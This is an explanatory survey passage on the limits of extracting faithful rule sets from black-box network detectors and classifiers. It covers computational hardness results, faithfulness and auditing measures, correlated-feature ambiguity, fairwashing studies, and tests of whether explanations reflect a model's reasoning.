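Their 2023 paper proves that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even with queries. A polynomial-time method would give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, a large class that includes many scheduling and routing problems. Most computer scientists consider this impossible, an assumption written NP ≠ RP. The result holds even if the tree is allowed to disagree with the model on a small, fixed share of inputs.

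The proof starts with a graph, a set of points joined by edges, and gives each point one yes-or-no feature. The model returns 1 when exactly two features are "yes" and an edge joins their points. For a modified version of this model, the size of the smallest decision tree depends closely on the graph's smallest vertex cover, the smallest set of points that touches every edge. Finding that set is NP-hard, even approximately. Queries do not help, because each one only reveals whether an edge exists. The problem remains hard if the learner receives a complete description of the model, even in the form of a larger decision tree.

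Koch, Strassle and Tan also published three related papers. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (July 2024) extends the 2023 result to trees that need only be close to the smallest size. *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (2022) gives lower bounds on running time when the learner has a full description of the model. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (September 2024) covers learning from random examples without queries.

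Some of their results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the hypothesis that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which uses no randomness, so the randomised version of ETH is false too.

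| Paper | What is hard | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | finding the smallest tree, with queries | NP ≠ RP | stands |
| July 2024 | finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest, with queries | NP ≠ RP | stands |
| July 2024 | the same for factors that grow with the tree's size | no randomised quasipolynomial algorithm for SAT | stands |
| 2022 | building an accurate tree in polynomial time, and in somewhat longer times | randomised ETH | lost its support |
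| 2022 | beating the best known running time | a conjecture about the Set-Cover problem | weaker, because ETH-based results were evidence for the conjecture |
| September 2024 | finding a tree slightly better than guessing in polynomial time, from random examples | W[1] ≠ FPT | stands |
| September 2024 | the same with more time, for trees of limited size | ETH or the stronger Gap-ETH | lost its support |

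Quasipolynomial time is slightly longer than polynomial time and far shorter than the time the new 3-SAT algorithms need. W[1] ≠ FPT is a standard assumption about problems such as finding k points in a graph that are all joined to each other. It implies that the running time for such problems cannot be a function of k multiplied by a fixed power of the graph's size.

A result that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The refutation also has no immediate practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

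A similar obstacle applies to rule sets. Koch and colleagues cite a 2006 proof by Vitaly Feldman that learning a DNF formula with queries is NP-hard if the output must also be a DNF formula of the required kind.

These are worst-case results, so they do not show that any particular detector is hard to summarise. But they help explain why practical extractors build trees greedily, without a guarantee that the result is close to the smallest possible tree. If an extractor returns 300 rules, the detector may need that many, or the search may have missed a much shorter list. Koch and colleagues also mention a nearly polynomial query method from 2022 that works when inputs are spread uniformly. It offers little help with one-class detectors, whose normal region may fill a tiny fraction of the space.

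### Checking explanations from outside

Sometimes the person checking an explanation cannot choose the queries. A vendor might give a customer a log of decisions with an explanation for each, but no way to submit new inputs.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures of faithfulness. Consistency is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same label from the model. Sufficiency is the probability that an input to which an explanation applies gets the same label as the input being explained, even if its own explanation is different. For Anchors, sufficiency equals the average precision of the rules.

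For an extracted tree, the two measures are equal, because each input falls in exactly one leaf. If the detector accepts 95% of the flows in a leaf, two random flows from that leaf get the same label with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%.

Estimating either measure requires at least two inputs to which the same explanation applies. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a sample size roughly proportional to the number of distinct explanations is enough. They tested this with decision trees that served as both model and explanation, so the correct value was always 1. For a tree with 64 leaves, the estimate was accurate after very few samples. With 2,048 leaves, the estimate needed 4,300 samples to reach even 0.9.

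An explainer that gives every input a different explanation cannot be checked with a finite number of queries. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that produce identical explanations on any finite sample, although one has perfect consistency and sufficiency and the other scores 0.5 on both. A short rule set is therefore easier to check as well as to read.

The measures also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split income data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other.

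*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that pair a region around an input with a simple model that should match the black box there. An Anchors rule is one example, where the region is a box and the simple model is a single label. An auditor sees random inputs with their labels and explanations and must estimate how often an explanation's error rate within its region exceeds a chosen limit.

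The amount of data needed depends mainly on λ, the share of inputs in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the minimum grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, and that a simple auditing method comes close to it. This minimum applies even when every explanation is a box with one label. If a region holds 0.1% of inputs, a log of 10,000 decisions contains about ten from that region. If it holds one input in a billion, the log will almost certainly contain no second example to compare.

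Regions that small can be unavoidable when there are many features. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Suppose an explanation for a point on the outer sphere uses a ball as its region and a linear model inside it. Then either the explanation is wrong on at least a sixth of the inputs in its region, or the region holds at most 3^(1 − d) of all inputs, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one in a billion.

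Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. For extracted rules, choosing the queries already helps a great deal, because an analyst can generate inputs inside a rule's box even if real traffic rarely falls there. If the detector accepts all of 3,000 random inputs from the box, the rule's precision on inputs generated this way is above 99.9%, with 95% confidence. The same guarantee for 20 rules at once takes about 6,000 queries per rule, or 120,000 in total.

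## How rules that match the detector can still misexplain it

Random queries can show that a rule set nearly always gives the same label as the detector, but not that it does so for the same reasons. If an operator blocks a client because its packets are smaller than a rule allows, but the detector flagged it because of their timing, the operator has acted on a false reason. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the detector's decisions depend on, and matching labels are only partial evidence of that.

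### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that captured everything the model computes would equal the model and make the black box unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be inaccurate somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of inputs, its explanations are incorrect for the other 10%. A user who cannot tell which explanations are incorrect has no good reason to trust any of them, or the model they describe.

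An analyst who can query the detector can partly answer Rudin's argument. With one query, the analyst can check whether the rules and the detector agree on a particular flow, and discard the explanation if they don't. Perfect agreement is also possible in principle for some detectors. An isolation forest's score is constant between its cuts, so a long enough list of boxes would match it everywhere, but the list would be too long for anyone to read. Rudin's argument is strongest when a customer receives a short rule set and cannot query the detector behind it.

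A more important problem, according to Rudin, is that an explanation may almost always predict the model's output and still use completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in this kind of data, so COMPAS may use only those two and still produce scores that a model using race can approximate. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

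Rudin proposes using a readable model from the start. A list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features. Network flows are data of this kind, which supports Fu and colleagues' decision to learn boxes directly.

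### Faithful in degrees, or faithful to the record

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object to calling an explanation unfaithful because of a single counterexample. They accept that every explanation loses information, so every explanation would eventually fail this test, and the test could not separate useful explanations from useless ones. They call for measures of how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or in a given region of the input space. With extracted rules, an analyst could trust a rule for web traffic that has passed many checks and reject one for database traffic that has failed several.

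They also question Rudin's alternative, because the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still needs testing. Researchers once treated attention weights, which control how a language model combines words, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on this. The claim is easier to defend when the rules themselves are the detector, since all the detector does is compare a flow with the rules' limits.

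Jacovi and Goldberg point out that inferring faithfulness from fidelity assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. If a surrogate and a detector give different labels, the surrogate is unfaithful on that input. But matching labels don't show that the surrogate is faithful, because different calculations can lead to the same labels.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, avoid the problem by making no claim about the model's reasoning. They borrow from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory has to fit the observations but need not be true about what can't be observed. Their surrogate must match the black box on every recorded input. When a new input breaks the match, a documented procedure repairs the surrogate. They offer no guarantee for unrecorded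 inputs.

They tested the idea on a neural network that sorts abalone, a type of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. Their algorithm processes one input at a time:

1. Use LIME to score the features behind the network's label, and keep up to three with the highest positive scores.
2. Look for a box on those features that contains the input and has the same label.
3. If the input is outside every box, enlarge a box with the right label, as long as this creates no conflict with earlier inputs. Otherwise, create a new box.
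4. If the input is in a box with the wrong label, dissolve that box and place its inputs in other boxes.

After 4,177 inputs and 187 updates, 20 boxes matched the network on every recorded input. The list is short, but much of the classification happens when LIME selects the features. The boxes use 16 different combinations of features, so at least 12 combinations have only one box. Every input in a box has the same label, so for those combinations LIME's choice of features already determines the label. LIME needs the network's output to make that choice, so the 20 boxes cannot run without the network. At 5,000 artificial inputs per explanation, building them took about 21 million queries.

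Müller and colleagues acknowledge that several surrogates can match a black box perfectly and still work differently. Recording LIME's scores as well as the labels rules out some of these surrogates, but makes the result depend on LIME's reliability. Their standard suits an auditor who wants a consistent record of a model's past behaviour, but someone who plans to load rules into a firewall also needs evidence about future traffic.

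### Two correlated features, two explanations

Different explanations can have the same fidelity. For example, a hypothetical detector accepts flows with more than 5,000 bytes in total and ignores the number of packets. If every packet in the recorded traffic is 100 bytes long, a rule that accepts flows with more than 50 packets matches the detector on that traffic just as well as a rule that accepts flows with more than 5,000 bytes.

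| Flow | Packets | Total bytes | Detector | Rule A: more than 50 packets | Rule B: more than 5,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20 | 2,000 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Recorded | 45 | 4,500 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Recorded | 60 | 6,000 | normal | normal | normal |
| Recorded | 90 | 9,000 | normal | normal | normal |
| New | 20 | 12,000 | normal | flagged | normal |
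| New | 80 | 3,200 | flagged | normal | flagged |

Both rules have 100% fidelity on the recorded flows, and more flows of the same kind would not distinguish them. An operator who believed Rule A would look for missing packets when the detector was reacting to missing bytes. The difference matters when packet sizes change. An attacker who sends 80 packets of 40 bytes each would pass Rule A, but the detector would flag the flow.

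In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) use the same idea to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. In their proof, two features are always equal. The model tests whether one is at least zero, and the explanation applies the same test to the other. They also show that a misleading explanation can have high fidelity when the features are not identical, provided that a simple model can reconstruct the feature that the explanation omits from the others.

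The number of possible explanations doubles with each condition that could use either of two interchangeable features, so a rule set with five such conditions has 32 versions that fit the data equally well. A tree-building algorithm chooses between such features based on tiny differences in the sample. This may be one reason repeated extractions from Bastani and colleagues' diabetes model shared only about two-thirds of their splits.

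An analyst can often tell the two rules apart by querying the detector. In the table, one query with 20 packets and 12,000 bytes is enough to reject Rule A. Trustee would never make that query, because it uses only existing records. TREPAN might, because it draws each feature separately, which breaks the correlation that makes the two rules look the same. The analyst still has to choose combinations of feature values that real traffic could produce.

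Some ties between rules are harmless. If a data set lists duration in both seconds and milliseconds, a rule that limits one and a rule that sets the equivalent limit on the other will make the same predictions on every real flow, so the analyst can pick whichever is easier to read.

### Rules that hide the features a model uses

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations change people's judgement. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features each. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court, and all of them rejected race and gender.

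The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and leaving out the two features the students wanted. They wrote the model as readable rules so some participants could judge it directly. They also extracted three rule sets from it, controlling which of the four features each could contain. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one rule set and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

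| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with all four features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

The two rule sets that left out race and gender led most participants to trust a model that almost nobody trusted after seeing it directly. This happened even though participants had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The most misleading rule set scored only 0.7 percentage points lower on fidelity than the one that included race and gender, so its score gave little indication that it was misleading.

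Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% would be one person in 11, and 88% is probably eight in nine. The difference between those two groups is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be. The study also measured trust with a single yes-or-no question to students, so it does not show how judges would behave in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani let the other six students explore several explanations, including rules that first divided defendants by race or gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. The test was very small, but the same approach may also be useful for detectors. An analyst who suspects that a detector relies on a particular feature can extract rules that must split on that feature and compare the branches.

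Extracted rules could mislead a security team in the same way without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues give the example of a detector that recognises denial-of-service attacks by the sender's address, because all the attacks in its training data came from one machine. If the analyst leaves the address out of the rules' features, the extractor may use packet size or timing instead. Those rules would look sensible and match the detector on the test data, but they would hide its reliance on the address, which is the kind of shortcut that Trustee exposed in other detectors.

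### Fairwashing

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) studies surrogates that make a model look fairer than it is. The paper measures unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

A surrogate can shrink the gap in approval rates between two groups while changing few labels. Suppose a model approves 200 of 500 people in one group and 100 of 500 in another, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that refuses 25 of the approved people in the first group and approves 25 of the refused people in the second has a gap of 10 points. It changed 50 labels out of 1,000, so its fidelity is 95%.

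To find such surrogates, Aïvodji and colleagues search for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the model give different predictions. A larger β puts more weight on looking fair, and a larger λ favours shorter lists. The researchers tried 12 combinations of β and λ on each of two data sets and kept 50 rule lists for each combination. They then picked the list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the model.

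| Data set | Fidelity | Model's gap | Rule list's gap | Importance rank of the sensitive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.908 | 0.13 | 0.058 | gender: 2nd in the model, last in the rules |
| Reoffending | 0.748 | 0.17 | 0.080 | race: 5th in the model, 13th in the rules |

In the reoffending result, the rules are not a very convincing deception because they disagree with the model on about a quarter of the people. A small gap means little without high fidelity, since a rule list that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap.

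The same weakness affects their test of individual explanations. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had classified unfavourably, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction and had no gap among similar people. A list that rejects everyone would also pass this test, so the result is better evidence that one explanation can easily satisfy a complaint than that the rules are good.

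Two years later, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found stronger evidence in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four data sets and four definitions of unfairness. Their main results are for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, not for rules. The logistic regression surrogates were less than half as unfair as the models they described, with fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default. The original credit models had gaps of only 2 or 3 percentage points, so there was little unfairness to hide.

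The surrogates also kept similar fidelity for people they had not been built to convince, and when the researchers compared them with other models. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot rely on a drop in fidelity to detect fairwashing. They propose measuring how much unfairness varies among all surrogates with high fidelity. If the range is wide, whoever chose the surrogate could have chosen one that makes the black box look fairer than it is.

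Another check compares fidelity between groups. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large differences can suggest fairwashing, but that any imperfect surrogate will show some differences. It also notes that no known method can rule out fairwashing in general. The made-up example would pass this check because fidelity is 95% in both groups. The direction of the disagreements reveals the problem, since the surrogate's disagreements are all extra refusals in one group and all extra approvals in the other.

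An auditor who can query the model can measure the gap without the surrogate, by running the model on the 1,000 people and comparing the approval rates of 40% and 20%. But a model may give different outputs for artificial queries than for real ones, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reproduces an attack that makes LIME and SHAP rank a discriminatory feature as unimportant.

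### Rules can use only the features they receive

Sometimes an explanation misses the real reason for a detector's decision because the explanation's features cannot express it. For example, a detector that reads raw packet contents may respond to patterns that limits on duration or mean packet size cannot describe. The extractor will then find the best substitute those features allow, even if it is a poor one.

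In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in text classifiers. They fine-tuned small language models for tasks such as detecting spam and toxic comments, then extracted rules from them using two kinds of features. Surface features record whether a particular word appears in the text. Internal readouts translate the model's intermediate calculations into words, so "hate" can be active for a comment that does not contain the word. For each kind, they selected the features whose frequency differed most between the classifier's two labels and fitted a simple weighted score of those features to the labels. The table gives fidelity with 16 features of each kind.

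| Task | Surface words | Internal readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Formality | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 69.8% | 89.5% |
| Sarcasm | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Sentiment | 62.3% | 84.3% |
| Toxicity | 61.0% | 90.5% |

On toxicity, the surface rules do little better than always predicting the classifier's more common label, which would match it 57.2% of the time. Adding words did not close the gap with rules that use internal readouts. On the five tasks other than sarcasm, rules with 32 surface words averaged 74.6%, compared with 91.6% for rules with 16 internal readouts. Spam is the exception because a few words, such as "click" and "cash", identify much of it.

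The names of the internal readouts are easy to misread. On average, fewer than 10% of activations coincided with the named word. In the complaint "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the feature called "amazing" became active at "soooo", so someone who took the rule literally would wrongly look for praise.

Gao and colleagues deleted the words linked to the strongest active feature to check whether the readouts identified text that affected the classifier's score. Compared with deleting the same number of random words, this moved the score in the rule's predicted direction 12 percentage points more often. In one toxic comment, the "hate" feature was active at the words "dark" and "shameless", and deleting them changed the label. The deletions often changed several features at once, so the test supports the rules as a whole more than any single condition.

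J-Miner needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it does not work on a true black box. But Gao and colleagues also trained a small text model to predict the 16 readouts from the text alone. With these predictions, the same rules matched the classifier on 91.1% of inputs across all six tasks, compared with 88.8% with the real readouts. The text therefore contained most of the necessary information, and the surface rules fell short because single words were too crude.

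A second version of the text model also learned to imitate the classifier's labels. Its fidelity rose to 93.3%, but its F1 score for predicting the internal readouts fell from 0.686 to 0.655. This is direct evidence that training a surrogate to match a model's labels can make it explain less accurately how the model reaches them.

Gao and colleagues describe two related methods that tie rules to a model's internals. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) builds rules from neurons whose activity exceeds a set threshold. *MechaRule* (2026) looks for small groups of neurons and checks whether switching them off disrupts the behaviour a rule describes.

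### Testing reasons by changing things

The most direct way to test an explanation is to change what it identifies as important and see whether the model responds as expected. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in its definition of a faithful surrogate. The study examined three pretrained models that predict the labels of new rows from a table of labelled examples. Their average accuracy across 49 data sets was almost equal, at 85.4%, 86.4% and 86.0%.

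TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a vote among similar rows, while TabICLv2 behaves as if it compares each new row with the average example of each class. A surrogate counts as faithful only if its predictions closely match the model's and the model keeps working when the researchers preserve only the components specified in the surrogate. The proposed surrogates passed on 40 of the 49 data sets for TabPFNv2 and 43 for TabICLv2.

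In a separate test, making TabPFNv2 give every row an equal vote at the layer where the voting seemed to happen reduced its accuracy from 87% to 49%, which is strong evidence that the vote matters. Accuracy alone would have been much less informative, because three different methods had nearly the same accuracy on TabICLv2. Comparing rows with class averages gave 85.4%, comparing them with their nearest neighbours gave 85.6%, and a fitted linear model gave 85.9%.

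An analyst can test a rule by changing a black box's inputs, even without being able to change its components. In the example with two correlated features, the analyst could take the accepted flow with 60 packets and 6,000 bytes and send the same bytes in 40 packets. Rule A predicts an alarm, but the detector still accepts the flow. Features that a rule leaves out also need testing, because changing them should not affect the label while the flow still satisfies the rule. The VPN network tested with Trustee failed the check on features the rule includes, since changing all three bytes in the extracted tree left the network's performance unchanged.

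Local rules need a similar check, because an anchor that passes at 95% precision can still have exceptions. Suppose a detector flags flows that have small packets and last less than ten seconds. If 97% of the sampled flows with small packets are that short, "small packets" passes as an anchor, even though the detector also requires a short duration. Querying the detector with a small-packet flow that lasts 30 seconds would reveal the missing condition.

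An analyst with access to the detector's internals can also use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions, to look for an input that satisfies the rule but that the detector labels differently. For a detector made of decision trees, the solver can either find such an exception or prove that none exists, whereas sampling can only find exceptions. The solver considers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones, so the analyst should add conditions that exclude flows that could never occur.

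Researchers can also test an extraction method on models whose flaws they already know. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) does this with medical models that predict death or dependency. The researchers planted flaws in copies of the models, and a language model examined each copy only by querying it, typically in about 16 minutes. It also built a surrogate for each. On average, its surrogates differed from the models by 0.126 in log-odds, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's. For a patient with a 50% risk, these differences are about 3 and 5 percentage points.

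A surrogate that matches a detector's predictions more closely may still not expose its flaws, so it is valuable to test surrogates on detectors with planted flaws. The same design would work for network detectors. A team could train a detector on traffic in which every attack comes from one operating system, then check whether the extracted rules show that the detector relies on the operating system to identify attacks.

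### Whether people can use the rules

Even a faithful rule set explains little if it is too long or complex to read. An Interior Clustering Tree can produce 32,768 rules, which would take about 273 hours to read at 30 seconds each. The actual number of rules may be much smaller, since a tree cannot have more leaves than training flows, and Genos needed fewer than 30 rules on TON-IoT. An operator investigating one alarm needs only one region's rule, but that rule can contain up to 160 limits.

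Lakkaraju and Bastani cite a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it harder to predict a model's output from longer explanations. But short rules may leave people unable to predict many of the labels, as anchors did in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues.

In the 2023 paper, Li and colleagues compared their rules with their own understanding of four attacks, rather than testing the rules on users. One attack was the DDoS attack described earlier, and the table shows the other three. SQL injection sends unauthorised commands to a database, and a backdoor gives an attacker continuing access to a machine.

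| Attack | Limit for normal traffic | Attack's value |
|---|---|---|
| Port scan | more than 120 packets | 1 |
| Port scan | variance of packet size > 2,355.20 | 0 |
| SQL injection | mean backward packet size ≤ 415.58 | 435.80 |
| SQL injection | duration > 1.64 | 0.37 |
| Backdoor | largest packet > 275.28 | 48 |
| Backdoor | smallest packet > 49.41 | 40 |

Unlike in most of the later examples in *Ano2Rule*, all of these values fall outside their limits. The interpretations are also reasonable, since a scan sends a single probe to each port and a backdoor sends tiny packets to keep its connection open. But Li and colleagues knew which attack they were explaining, and it is easy to find a reason after the fact. If the DDoS flow had contained unusually large packets, they could have pointed out that some floods use large packets.

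They acknowledge in a footnote that security experts in general may not share their interpretations. They write in their appendix that the best test of trust would be a trial in which experts inspect the rules, but that it would need enough participants to balance out individual opinions. They think the usual reliance on measures such as fidelity is a sign of a gap between research and practice.

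Such a trial would still not show whether the rules are faithful to the detector. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility. If experts understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation.

Li and colleagues recommend that an expert compare the broken limits with what is known about an attack. If the two differ widely, the fault could lie in the extracted rules instead of the detector, as with Rule A. If they agree, the rules could still be wrong, because the detector may rely on something correlated with the sensible feature that the expert expected and the rules use. Before retraining or approving the detector, the expert should change the feature in question and query the detector again.

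An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with its reasoning.

A more informative study would ask security operators to predict the detector's label on new flows, with and without the rules. Some of those flows should break the usual correlation between features such as packet count and total bytes. An operator who had learned Rule A would do well on ordinary traffic but fail on these flows.
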